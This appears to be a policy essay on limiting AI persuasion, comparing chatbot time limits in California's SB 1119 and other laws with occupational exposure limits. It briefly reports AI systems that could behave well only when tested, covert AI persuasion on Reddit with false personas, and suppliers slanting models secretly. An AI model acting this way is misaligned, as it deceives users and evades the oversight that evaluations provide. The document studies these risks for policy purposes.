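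In May 2024, 16 AI companies promised at a summit in Seoul to define the point at which a model's risks become intolerable. In February 2025, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed thresholds for eight kinds of risk. Their thresholds for persuasion and manipulation contain no numbers. One covers false information that causes immediate, severe harm and could cause more as it spreads. In their example of how to make a misinformation threshold more precise, the figures for reach and engagement are left as "x%" and "y%".

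They do propose a figure for another risk, that a model can tell whether it is in a test or in real use. They would treat accuracy of at least 60% as an intolerable risk, because the model might behave well only in tests. They could set this figure because guessing gives a baseline of 50%. Persuasion has no comparable baseline, since even an honest answer can change someone's mind.

Raman and colleagues also advise against treating every statistically significant effect as intolerable. On that advice, the covert effect on views of basic income would call for closer investigation but would probably not stop a model's release. They ask for wide safety margins and thresholds that outsiders help to set, citing a survey in which 51% to 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set the thresholds.

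In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Shanghai AI Lab (2025) tested models for persuasion against a "yellow line" for early warning and a "red line" for intolerable risk. Most of the 18 models it evaluated fell into the yellow zone, which calls for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. The lab counted a significant shift in opinion as successful persuasion. That measures what a model can do in a test, so it doesn't give a safe number of conversations per day.

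The laboratory's updated *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tested ten newer models and proposed training models to resist persuasion. Such training could stop someone from talking a model into a bad decision, but it would do little to reduce the persuasion that reaches its users.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the severe risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework and left it to other policies, such as its restrictions on political campaigning. In September, however, Google DeepMind added a capability level for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The level covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm, but its definition includes no numerical threshold.

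Other developers have left manipulation out of their safety frameworks without explaining why. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one of these frameworks at 0% for justifying the risks it excluded. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found it still unclear which specific thresholds would be appropriate for advanced AI in general.

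A threshold based on a model's capability can also imply a very different level of danger than a limit on exposure. The two models behind the basic income chatbot were very persuasive in single conversations, but the covert chatbot that ran on them had little effect in ordinary use. A capability test would measure only how persuasive the models were in single conversations, while a measure of exposure would also reflect how rarely basic income came up.

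Testing models avoids the need to log each user's conversations, but it does not account for how much people use a model after its release. Two models with the same score would be treated alike even if people consulted one once a year and talked to the other every evening.

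## Time limits and other controls on chatbots

Several governments already regulate how long people use chatbots. They set limits in minutes, which companies can easily read from their logs, but minutes are a poor measure of persuasion. California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, sets one of the clearest numerical limits. It is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. California State Senate's *A Victory for Children* reports that the bill passed by 39 votes to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026.

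### California's hourly and daily limits

The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires companies to apply two time limits to users under 18 from July 2027. A child may spend up to one hour in a continuous session with a companion chatbot, and up to two hours a day across all the companion chatbots that one company controls. Only a parent with a linked account can change either limit.

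The law's definition of "companion chatbot" includes any AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a person's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. General assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini can qualify, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026). The law exempts chatbots that employers provide only to their staff, so it does not apply in the workplace, the only setting that occupational limits cover.

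The two limits resemble the short-term limit and the eight-hour average for a solvent, except that California's one-hour limit caps only duration, while a solvent's short-term limit caps concentration.

SB 1119 also sets no minimum break between sessions, whereas ACGIH requires at least an hour between short periods of high exposure. A child could apparently stop after an hour, wait a minute and start again. Because the daily allowance renews at midnight, a child who started at 10 p.m. could use a chatbot for nearly four hours by 2 a.m. Each company counts only its own chatbots, so a child who used three companies' services could spend six hours a day with them.

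Two hours a day is also far more than most experiments have tested. In the trial of relationship-seeking AI, participants talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes each weekday, or 100 to 200 minutes over the month. A child could reach that total in two days without exceeding the California limit. Conversations in the *Levers* experiments averaged nine minutes, so 13 would fit into two hours. The participants in these experiments were adults, and the results are little help in judging whether harm to a child begins after two hours or after ten minutes.

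The time limits could also apply to adults, because a company must either determine its users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. It determines age mainly from the age bracket a parent enters when setting up a child's phone or computer. A company that protects everyone may relax the time limits only for users it actually knows to be adults.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm because a company ignored the time limits can also sue, but emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress. The child would presumably have to show that the extra time caused the harm, and research on heavy use has not shown causation even for large groups.

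### The evidence behind the hours

An occupational health agency would normally publish the studies behind a limit and explain how it derived the number from them. The legislature's analyses of SB 1119 contain little of this. Neither the Assembly committee's analysis nor the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026) explains the choice of one hour or two. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026) presents the bill as a response to the risk of "prolonged" use but does not define the word.

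The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026) quotes a letter about an almost identical bill, in which the Los Angeles school district praised the one-hour and two-hour limits. The district warned that prolonged use could harm students' physical and mental health, but the quoted passage offers no evidence for either limit.

The committees did collect evidence that chatbots can harm children. They described deaths, lawsuits, and a letter in which 42 state attorneys general reported chatbots grooming children and encouraging self-harm. The Assembly committee also cited a report in which Minnesota's attorney general names overuse and addiction as primary risks. According to the report, about half of teenagers use companion chatbots, 24% at least weekly and 11% daily. These figures measure how often teenagers use the chatbots, but not how long they spend on them or how the harm changes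 with longer use.

Some evidence weighs against a time limit. Both privacy committees cite a 2026 study of sycophancy by Cheng and colleagues, which found that AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people's answers did. A single conversation with a sycophantic AI made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. If one conversation is enough to have this effect, a limit of two hours a day would not prevent most of it.

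TechNet, a technology trade group, objected to the hour limits on other grounds, but legislators kept them. It argued that the same limits could not suit both a virtual companion and a general assistant that a 17-year-old uses for schoolwork. It also pointed out that the bill already required each company to assess the risks of its own product, so a fixed limit would override that assessment.

The objection has some merit. In a factory, the permitted exposure time depends on the strength of the hazard. Under OSHA's noise rule, an employer who makes a machine 5 decibels quieter doubles the time a worker may spend beside it. SB 1119 allows two hours regardless of how a chatbot behaves, so a company gains no extra time by making its chatbot safer.

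The two limits are therefore more like a household rule about television than an occupational limit. A household rule can be sensible without a dose-response curve, especially if parents can change it. But nobody can say how much harm these limits should prevent, which will make it hard to judge whether they have worked.

### Reminders instead of limits

Other rules set no time limit but require the chatbot to interrupt users with a message. California's earlier law, SB 243 of 2025, requires companies to remind known minors at least every three hours that they should take a break and that the chatbot is not human. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires a notice to users of all ages that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues.

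Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises China's rules on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026. The rules cover services that imitate a person's character and communication style to provide continuing emotional interaction, but exclude work assistants, customer service and educational tools. The summary lists the two-hour reminder among companies' duties to users who show signs of excessive dependence or addiction. On that reading, the reminder responds to symptoms, somewhat like the specialist referral that follows an abnormal blood test under OSHA's benzene rule.

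| Rule | People covered | Time provision | Main harms targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1119 | Under-18s | One hour per session and two hours a day by default | Self-harm, severe emotional harm and other harms to children |
| California, SB 243 | Users known to be minors | Break reminder at least every three hours | Self-harm, sexual content, mistaking AI for a person |
| New York, AI companion law | All users | Notice at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human | Self-harm, mistaking AI for a person |
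| China, human-like AI rules | Users of any age who show dependence | Reminder after every two consecutive hours | Emotional dependence and addiction |
| China, mode for minors | Under-18s | Usage time limits and periodic reminders of reality | Dependence and harm to development |

None of these time provisions was designed to limit opinion change. SB 1119 defines the harms it covers as physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious invasions of privacy and unlawful discrimination. A chatbot that shifted a teenager's politics would cause none of these. A separate article of the Chinese rules comes closer, because it forbids emotional manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions against their own interests. Xinhua (2026) describes the rules' overall aim as curbing emotional dependency.

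Fines under the Chinese rules are capped at 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, though regulators can also order a company to stop providing the service. In California, a negligent violation affecting 1,000 children could cost up to $5 million.

SB 1119 repeals the three-hour reminder. TechNet had complained that keeping it would leave companies facing two overlapping standards. The new law requires "usage reminders", which it does not specify, and a notice that the child is talking to AI, repeated "periodically" in long conversations. A coalition of business groups objected in *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (California Chamber of Commerce, 2026) that the bill did not define "periodically", so companies could not tell when they had broken the rule. The final law still does not define the term.

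The change also appears to leave a gap in which California law would require neither the old break reminder nor the new time limits. The repeal has no delayed starting date, so under California's usual rule it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The replacement duties begin six months later.

### Whether limits and reminders work

The best evidence on time limits for children comes from video games. In 2019 China limited under-18s to 90 minutes of online play on most days and three hours on public holidays. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) examined the effect using records of about 7 billion hours of play. It defined heavy play as using an account for more than four hours a day on six days a week.

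Heavy play did not fall after the rules came in. An account was 1.14 times as likely to show heavy play in any given week afterwards, an increase too small for the researchers to consider meaningful. The records covered only games built with one company's software and did not give players' ages, so adults' play could have hidden a fall among children. The study therefore cannot rule out an effect on children, but it gives no sign of the large reduction the government wanted.

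Children could get around those limits by borrowing an adult's account. California's limits have a similar weakness, because a chatbot may classify a child who uses a parent's phone as an adult.

A limit that people kept to might do some good. In a study by Zhao and colleagues, a two-week break from AI assistants slightly reduced loneliness. But those participants stopped using AI altogether, whereas a two-hour limit would not affect a child who was using a chatbot for 30 minutes a day.

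There is even less evidence on break reminders. Neither privacy committee cites a trial of one, and none of the persuasion experiments described above included one. A reminder after three hours also comes late, since by then a person could have had 20 conversations of the length used in the *Levers* experiments.

The part of the message that says the chatbot is not human may also have little effect, because users often know this already. The Assembly committee quotes research by Fraser and colleagues, who report that users are often fully aware of it when they reflect on it but still find the relationship meaningful. Such notices might do more to counter the belief that AI is conscious, but the trial of relationship-seeking AI did not test them.

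An interruption might work better at a moment of danger. AB 1988, another California bill from 2026, would require a chatbot to encourage users to seek human help if they made a credible statement of intent to harm themselves or others. If the user then repeated or escalated the statement, the chatbot would have to stop for 20 minutes. This pause could interrupt a crisis ten minutes into a conversation, 50 minutes before SB 1119's limit would apply. But the chatbot would have to detect the crisis, and a 20-minute silence might feel like abandonment to someone with nobody else to talk to.

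### The hygienist's order of preference

Occupational hygienists treat limits on a worker's hours as one of the weaker protections. Their hierarchy of controls ranks measures higher the less they depend on people behaving as planned.

| Preference | In a workplace | For chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Eliminate the hazard | Stop using the solvent | Remove simulated romance or hidden persuasion |
| 2. Substitute something safer | Use a less toxic solvent | Replace a flattering model with a plainer one |
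| 3. Engineer the exposure down | Enclose the machine or ventilate the room | Turn off memory and notifications, or shorten replies |
| 4. Change how people work | Shorten shifts, train staff and put up signs | Limit hours, remind users and disclose that they are talking to AI |
| 5. Protect the individual | Respirators and earplugs | Teach people to resist persuasion |

An exposure limit is the amount of a hazard that may reach a worker, and controls are the means of staying below it. If workplace air contains too much benzene, the employer must first try to clean it. OSHA's asbestos rule forbids employers from meeting the limit by rotating workers through the dusty job, which would lower each person's dose by exposing more people.

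California's time limit combines the two, because a company can comply only by cutting the time a child spends with the chatbot. If regulators could limit the dose of persuasion itself, a company could comply by changing what the chatbot writes, without cutting that time. Even without a usable unit of dose, legislators can require the better controls directly, and several of the same laws do.

### Removing harmful features

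SB 1119 requires companies to take reasonable measures against many chatbot behaviours towards children, including expressing romantic interest, claiming to be conscious or to feel emotion, encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, discouraging breaks, and asking for purchases to keep the relationship going. China bans virtual partners and virtual family members for minors. New York's S9051B, which the legislature passed in 2026, bars features such as flattery from chatbots for minors.

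These rules address the hazard more directly than time limits do. The trial by Kirk and colleagues supports targeting such features, because a chatbot's warmth affected attachment even when the schedule was fixed. The curve for belief in AI consciousness was a straight line, which suggests that banning claims of consciousness should also help, even if companies comply imperfectly.

Attachment is harder to control because it peaks when a chatbot is moderately warm. SB 1119 prohibits praise that is excessive and disproportionate to the context, and a company could respond by making an extremely effusive chatbot moderately warm, which would increase attachment. The bans on romance and on claiming a special relationship with the child might prevent that, but a warm and attentive chatbot would probably remain lawful. Several groups wanted the law to go further. A teachers' union asked for a ban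 on simulating friendship or affection with children, and other advocates asked California to follow New York's bill.

The Children's Advocacy Institute opposed an early version of SB 1119 outright. It argued that no law adequately protects children if it lets companies manipulate them emotionally to keep them coming back. That version already covered "excessively sycophantic" replies, but defined them partly by whether they were meant to increase engagement or did so, and partly by whether they were likely to impair the user's autonomy. Industry groups called the definition subjective and asked for a list of specific conduct instead. A startup association added that a vague rule invited censorship.

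The final wording is closer to what industry asked for. A company can examine a reply for disproportionate praise, whereas it would need an experiment to learn whether the reply impaired a child's autonomy. But a list of conduct misses any method of influence that nobody thought to include. It also omits the strongest method in the *Levers* experiments, which was to supply many factual claims, and few people would want to ban that.

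Even specific prohibitions can be hard to apply. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that rules against diagnosing a child or encouraging continued use might also cover general wellness advice or ordinary attempts to keep a conversation going. It warned that companies might withdraw useful tools rather than risk a penalty.

Newsom had made a similar objection to an earlier and stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging self-harm. Companies cannot easily rule out such harms with a language model, and Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025 because it might amount to a total ban. He argued that teenagers need to learn how to use AI safely. Limits on solvents rarely face this objection, because workers don't need to inhale solvents to learn to use them safely.

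### Europe's ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act protects adults as well as children. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique materially distorts a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and the result must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

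The Act separately bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. According to one of the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, the harm in such cases can accumulate over time. A regulator could therefore consider months of small influences together, although the Act gives no method for adding them up.

Most of the persuasion that researchers have measured would probably fall outside the ban. The AI's hidden aim in the petition experiments might count as deception that changed a decision, but signing a petition about nuclear disarmament is unlikely to count as significant harm. The case against the covert chatbot that argued about basic income would be even weaker, since its average effect was close to zero. The European Commission's guidelines also allow lawful persuasion that is open about its methods and respects people's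 autonomy.

The ban suits serious fraud better than gradual influence. A person who lost their savings after a chatbot deceived them would have a clear injury, and the regulator would not need a dose-response curve to establish it. For the same reason, the ban cannot replace an exposure limit, which is meant to apply before anyone is harmed.

### Changing the design

A company can reduce exposure to a useful but risky feature through design. Under SB 1119, push notifications are off by default for children, and a chatbot can't use earlier conversations in later ones by default. Users aged 16 and over may have this kind of memory if the company has effective safeguards against the loss of other protections. A limit on the number of turns in a conversation is one safeguard mentioned in the law.

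Turning off notifications is easy to justify because it gives a chatbot fewer chances to start a conversation with a child. The evidence for restricting a chatbot's memory is weaker, and the best reason to do so may be the faster disclosure of personal information that Akbulut and colleagues found.

The law also bars companies from targeting advertising with personal information from a child's conversation, but they may show advertisements that match an interest in goods or services the child expresses during the session. They must label these advertisements clearly, though the label may achieve as little as the "Sponsored" label did in the shopping experiments.

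The best-measured design change is holding the AI to human speed and length, which reduced its effect on opinion by about 30% in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. No time limit has been shown to reduce the effect as much, and this change worked within a single conversation. It would also make all answers slower and shorter, including those about homework or medicine, so a regulator would want to apply it only to persuasion.

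To reduce false beliefs, a company could instruct its chatbot to use only accurate information, as researchers already did in the GPT-4o conspiracy experiments. This safer substitute wouldn't limit anyone's hours, and users would lose very little that they wanted.

### Disclosure

Disclosure ranks lower because it leaves users to protect themselves. California requires a notice for users of any age if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human. The AI Act requires providers to tell people they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious.

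Such notices prevent one kind of deception, but Tomaino's experiments suggest that they may also lower people's resistance to persuasion. The warnings that Orchinik and Rand tested did reduce persuasion, but they told people that a model might have been instructed to persuade them, not whether it was human. A disclosure rule meant to limit persuasion would therefore have to reveal the purpose of the conversation and whose interests it serves, which neither three-hour notice does.

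### Auditing what chatbots write

Someone has to check that all these controls work. Employers sample the air near a worker because a ventilation system may fail without anyone noticing. The equivalent for chatbots is an outside audit, which can reveal where a company has failed to reduce exposure but does not reduce it directly.

Under SB 1119, companies must hire an independent auditor to examine their chatbots for children by January 2029 and every two years after that. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The auditor reports on the company's policies, internal controls, and tests of its safeguards. The company must send a summary of the report to the state's attorney general and publish a shorter summary. The attorney general can request the full report for cause, but must keep it confidential.

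Such an audit could pass a company with good procedures and a persuasive chatbot, because the law does not require the auditor to talk to the chatbot or measure its effects on people. Similarly, a hygienist who inspected only a ventilation system's maintenance records could pass a workplace with unsafe air.

Industry groups objected even to this kind of audit. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that auditors need clear standards, and that career researchers have not reached firm conclusions about how technology affects children. It also said that European audits are expensive and that each begins as soon as the last ends. TechNet worried about exposing confidential technical information. The legislature's concessions included replacing annual audits with audits every two years, which the group Oakland Privacy had also suggested, and dropping a plan to give researchers access to anonymised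 audit data.

The Chamber is right that an audit can't determine how long-term use affects a particular child, but it could answer narrower questions. An auditor could open test accounts, hold several hundred scripted conversations and count how often the chatbot flatters the user, claims to have feelings, states something false or discourages a break. To test for political influence, the auditor could recruit volunteers and compare their changes of opinion with a control group's, as *DeliberationBench* does.

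These tests would need repeating after every update, but SB 1119 requires an extra audit before a major update only if the company's own risk assessment shows a greater risk to children. An update that made a chatbot more politically persuasive would not trigger this audit, because opinion change is not among the harms the company has to assess.

The attorneys general who wrote to AI companies in December 2025 wanted more outside scrutiny than California adopted. They asked companies to let academics and civil society groups test systems before release and publish the results without company approval. Scripted tests of that kind would also avoid much of the privacy problem of personal dose records, because auditors would read conversations from test accounts rather than from real users.

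## Objections that better measurement would not answer

If researchers found a unit of dose that worked for every chatbot, and a reliable dose-response curve for every effect worth preventing, a regulator could support a limit on persuasion with evidence as strong as OSHA's for its benzene limit. Even then, people would interpret what they read, and companies would adapt to the rule. Shifts in opinion too small to injure anyone could still decide an election, and the law in many countries would protect the chatbot's output as speech.

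### People can reject a message

Unlike benzene, which a worker's lungs absorb whatever the worker thinks of it, an argument can be disputed, misunderstood or laughed at. Communication scholars have spent decades criticising the idea that a media message is a stimulus that produces a response in whoever receives it. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) argues that experiments on AI persuasion have quietly brought that idea back. Most of these experiments define persuasion as a short-term change in one person's attitude.

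To show what that definition misses, Wardle and colleagues read transcripts from the 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 Turbo argued against conspiracy theories. The people most invested in their theory often resisted, and some of them objected more to the chatbot than to its evidence. One complained that it interpreted everything as "sunshine and rainbows". Another was sick of talking to "a pile of wires and electrical impulses". Some believed that liberals program all chatbots. Readers can therefore take the same reply as expertise or as corporate messaging.

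The critique also applies to the dose. A toxicologist decides how much vapour each rat breathes, but a chatbot's user helps to write the conversation. The conspiracy chatbot produced 1.4 million words from a single paragraph of instructions, and what it wrote depended on what each person had said. Wardle and colleagues conclude that the experimenters could not control the intervention. If people who argue back receive more evidence than people who give in, the size of the dose partly reflects how much a person resisted.

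This criticism does not invalidate the measured effects, because a randomised experiment counts the people who rejected the message along with everyone else. Wardle and colleagues accept that such trials can show cause and effect, but want other methods used alongside them. The transcripts give examples of resistance but do not show how common it is. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 48% of the people who initially opposed a position supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders. About half of the opponents who talked to the AI still did not support the position, yet average opinion moved a long way. Occupational limits don't require everyone to respond alike either, since most people who work for 40 years at NIOSH's noise limit keep their hearing.

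Being able to reject a message also does little to protect people from false ones. In the same experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). False claims were about as strongly associated with opinion change as true ones. The researchers suspect that the AI's long, fast replies left people less time to think of counterarguments. But opinions adopted with little scrutiny usually fade sooner, and the AI's effect did not fade faster than the human persuaders'.

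The critique is strongest against the idea of a lasting limit. A chatbot's effect depends partly on what people believe about it, such as whether they think it is biased against their party, whereas benzene is equally toxic whether or not workers trust it. A regulator would therefore have to measure the dose-response curve again as public attitudes changed. Nearly all the research also comes from English speakers in richer countries, so a regulator could not assume that a curve measured in Britain held in Cameroon.

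Some people would oppose the limit even if the dose-response curve never changed, because it treats agreeing with an argument as something that happens to a person, like an injury. Someone who agrees with a good case for a new tax may be wrong, but they have used their judgement. This objection is a good reason to leave open argument alone but a poor reason to tolerate fraud, since the law already protects people from lies they could have seen through.

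### Companies can adapt to the rule

A company can respond to a cap on minutes of exposure by making its chatbot more persuasive in each minute, whereas a solvent does not become more toxic when a regulator shortens the shift.

In the experiments with expert persuaders, holding the AI to human speed and length cut its factual claims by about two thirds. If the total number of claims determines the effect, a company that started with the slower chatbot could offset a two-thirds cut in minutes by tripling the claims per minute.

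The company's users might not mind a more forceful chatbot. Participants in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* enjoyed the constrained AI about 6 points less than the ordinary one on a 100-point scale, although the long waits may explain that. The company would not have to plan the evasion. If it kept whichever version of its chatbot sold the most subscriptions or products under the cap, that version could be more forceful.

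Other units have their own loopholes.

| What the regulator caps | How a company could keep the effect | Evidence that this could work |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Longer, faster replies | Removing the limits on speed and length raised the effect from about 9.7 to 13.9 points |
| Messages | Longer replies | The same comparison, with 6.4 and 6.5 replies |
| Words | More claims per sentence | Claims predicted persuasion better than words did |
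| Claims | Requests for commitment instead of facts | The factual strategy won the fewest petition signatures |
| Measured opinion change | Influence on behaviour, or on opinions outside the survey | Some strategies raised signing without a significant change in attitude |

A cap on opinion change, like Kanwal and Tran's influence budget, is the hardest of these to evade, because every technique that moves the opinion uses up the budget. To evade it, a company would have to guess which opinions the regulator was measuring. The regulator could make that difficult by changing the questions, keeping them secret and recording what people do as well as what they think. It would also need to recruit real users, since a chatbot might behave differently with an auditor's test account.

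Another option is to make the permitted time depend on the chatbot's strength, as the noise rules do:

minutes allowed = permitted shift / shift per minute

Suppose the regulator permits a shift of 5 points and a chatbot moves opinion by half a point per minute in tests. Its users would get 10 minutes of persuasive conversation, or five if the company doubled the chatbot's strength. This assumes a linear dose-response relationship, so a real rule would need a more complicated formula. The company could no longer gain by making each minute more persuasive, and would have a reason to make its chatbot less forceful.

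Employers can also evade occupational limits by replacing a regulated solvent with an unregulated one that is just as harmful, and regulators respond with further rules. I think the same approach could work for chatbots in principle, but a factory takes months to change its process, while a company can rewrite a chatbot's instructions in an afternoon. A formula based on a chatbot's persuasive strength could therefore be out of date soon after the chatbot is tested.

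### Small shifts can decide elections

If a candidate leads an election by 505,000 votes to 495,000, a popular chatbot could reverse the result by moving 10,000 voters, or one in a hundred, to the challenger. None of these voters would have suffered an injury, and most would probably say they had changed their minds. A regulator looking only at individual risk might see no problem, since one in a hundred is below the excess risk of hearing impairment that NIOSH accepts, which is 8 in 100.

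Radiation specialists sometimes add everyone's doses into a collective dose, so that a tiny dose to millions of people can count as much as a large dose to a few. This measure only partly fits persuasion, because radiation doses only add up, while equally persuasive campaigns for opposing views can cancel out. A measure of collective persuasion would need to include the direction of influence as well as its size. A cap on each person's total exposure would restrict a balanced debate as much as a one-sided campaign of the same length.

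Cancelling out is less likely when many people listen to the same source. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, point out that most users of language models talk to ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, so an update to one model could shift a large population's beliefs in one direction. A simple model shows why the number of sources matters. If each of n equally popular sources has an independent slant that typically moves its audience by s points, the typical shift across the whole population is

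s / √n.

If s is 1 point, a hundred sources would typically shift the population by 0.1 points, three sources by about 0.6 and a single source by the full point. Real chatbots may offer even less protection than this, because their slants are probably not independent. The six models in *DeliberationBench* had similar effects on opinion.

Equal access to persuasive AI would not remove the danger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* describes how, even if every campaign could use the models, the companies that supply them could gain power by deciding which positions the models will argue for.

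### The scarcity of AI persuasion

The best answer to these fears is that AI does not yet seem to persuade many people outside experiments. Simon calls persuasiveness the easy part and thinks it is harder to get someone's attention, and harder still to change an opinion they already hold.

Tadepalli (2026) looked for an effect of AI persuasion in the 2026 US midterm elections in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending and lost badly. Polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points, whereas a late swing produced by the advertisements should have led the polls to underestimate the Republicans.

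A few campaigns also used chatbots to exchange text messages with voters. In one of them, only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied at all. Suppose that everyone who replied had moved as far as people did in the open conversation about basic income, where support shifted by 21 percentage points. The shift across the targeted voters would have been

0.017 × 21 ≈ 0.36 percentage points,

and views of candidates are probably harder to move than views of basic income. Covert foreign campaigns have done no better. In OpenAI's first report on influence operations that used its models, none of the five scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread.

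Linch (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for Forethought, a research organisation. Linch gives more weight to the small visible effects than to the experiments, and rates current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional persuader.

This evidence makes a huge effect unlikely, but it can't exclude a 1-point shift, because an ordinary polling error could hide one and nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the advertisements. Most of the money also wasn't spent on conversation. An advertisement made with AI reaches people in the same way as any other advertisement, so its failure is weak evidence about chatbots.

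Linch also describes an exception. Researchers in Zurich secretly had GPT-4o post on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Its accounts ranked around the 98th percentile of the forum's users at changing minds. In some posts it pretended to be a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. The forum's members were already giving the attention that Simon considers scarce, and they were unusually open to argument, so the result shows what AI can do once it has a willing audience.

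The company behind a popular chatbot has such an audience too. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, and they start the conversations themselves. The scarcity argument is therefore much more reassuring about campaigns and foreign governments than about suppliers. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, which imitated a supplier with a hidden agenda, the best estimate was a shift of 1 percentage point, with an interval that included zero. A shift of that size would be negligible for one person, but across the electorate it would be about enough to reverse the imaginary election.

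An exposure limit for each user would be a clumsy way to deal with a supplier whose models have a political slant. Even if every user stayed within a limit that allowed a 1-point shift, the combined effect could still change the result of an election. Auditing the most popular models for a consistent slant would address the problem more directly, without limiting how long users could talk about politics.

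### Courts and the right to listen

In the United States, a limit on exposure to chatbots could be unlawful even if it prevented measurable harm, because the First Amendment protects both speech and people's access to it. Workplace limits on benzene don't face this objection because there is no constitutional right to inhale it.

Courts first ask whether a law restricts speech because of its content. If it does, it must pass strict scrutiny, meaning it must be the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling public interest. A law that regulates only the time, place or manner of speech faces intermediate scrutiny, so it must serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

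Virginia's time limit on social media turned out to be the first kind of law, although a time limit sounds like the second. Senate Bill 854, which took effect in January 2026, requires social media companies to limit users under 16 to one hour a day on each service, unless a parent changes the limit. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and YouTube, sued, arguing that the state cannot make anyone read a book "in one-hour chunks". On 27 February, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia blocked enforcement while the case continues (*Memorandum Opinion*, 2026).

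Judge Patricia Giles treated Virginia's one-hour limit as a restriction on content because the law exempted services devoted mainly to news, sports, entertainment or shopping. Officials would have to examine what a service carried to know whether the limit applied. Her decision did not rest on weak evidence of harm. Virginia submitted a paediatrician's declaration that linked excessive use to addiction, anxiety, depression and self-harm, and NetChoice did not challenge its accuracy. Giles also agreed that protecting children was a compelling interest.

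Giles then found that the law probably restricted too much speech. A child could not watch a church service longer than an hour on YouTube without a parent's permission, but could watch a similar programme on a streaming service. Adults would have to prove their age to use a site freely. The law also restricted too little for its own purpose, because it exempted video games, which can also be addictive. Giles concluded that the law would probably fail even intermediate scrutiny.

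Virginia objected that parents were not using the controls they already had. Giles replied that the question was whether less restrictive alternatives existed, not whether the limit would work, and suggested that the state could advertise those controls. On this view, Virginia may enforce a ban that a parent has chosen but may not impose its own limit and leave parents to lift it. California's time limits for chatbots also apply until a parent changes them, so they would be vulnerable if other courts reasoned the same way.

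Virginia appealed the injunction against its social media time limits. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Rejects Virginia Bid To Enforce Social Media Time Limits* (2026) reports that a divided panel of the Fourth Circuit refused in August to let the state enforce the law during the appeal. At a hearing in October, one judge complained of a "big brother atmosphere" and suggested he would keep the injunction, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Judge Sees 'Big Brother' In Va. Social Media Limits*. The appeal appears to be pending.

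Other appeals courts have sided with states. Masnick and Gellis of the technology blog Techdirt report that the Sixth Circuit ruled for Ohio's law on minors and social media in June 2026, a decision the blog attributes to moral panic. Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026) reports that in October the Eleventh Circuit rejected a challenge to Georgia's law on access for under-16s. The court also let Florida enforce its restrictions. MediaPost's *Florida Social Media Restrictions Likely Constitutional, Court Rules* (2026) quotes the court's remark that the conservative platform Truth Social was "just as likely as Instagram to be affected", which suggests that the judges saw no viewpoint bias. These rulings concern children's access to social media rather than an hourly allowance, so they do not settle the Virginia case.

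Chatbots also raise the question of whether a machine's output counts as speech. In May 2025, early in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida was not yet prepared to rule that it does. But the judge allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive the output. A limit could therefore violate users' rights even if the chatbot and its maker had none.

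Better measurement might make a persuasion limit harder to defend in court. A flat cap on minutes applies regardless of content, so it is more likely to face a more lenient test than strict scrutiny, but it also restricts homework and medical questions. A cap on persuasive claims would not restrict those conversations, but someone would have to read each one and decide which parts were persuasion, which would make strict scrutiny more likely. Companies could then cite experiments in which a short warning reduced persuasion, and argue that warnings were a less restrictive alternative.

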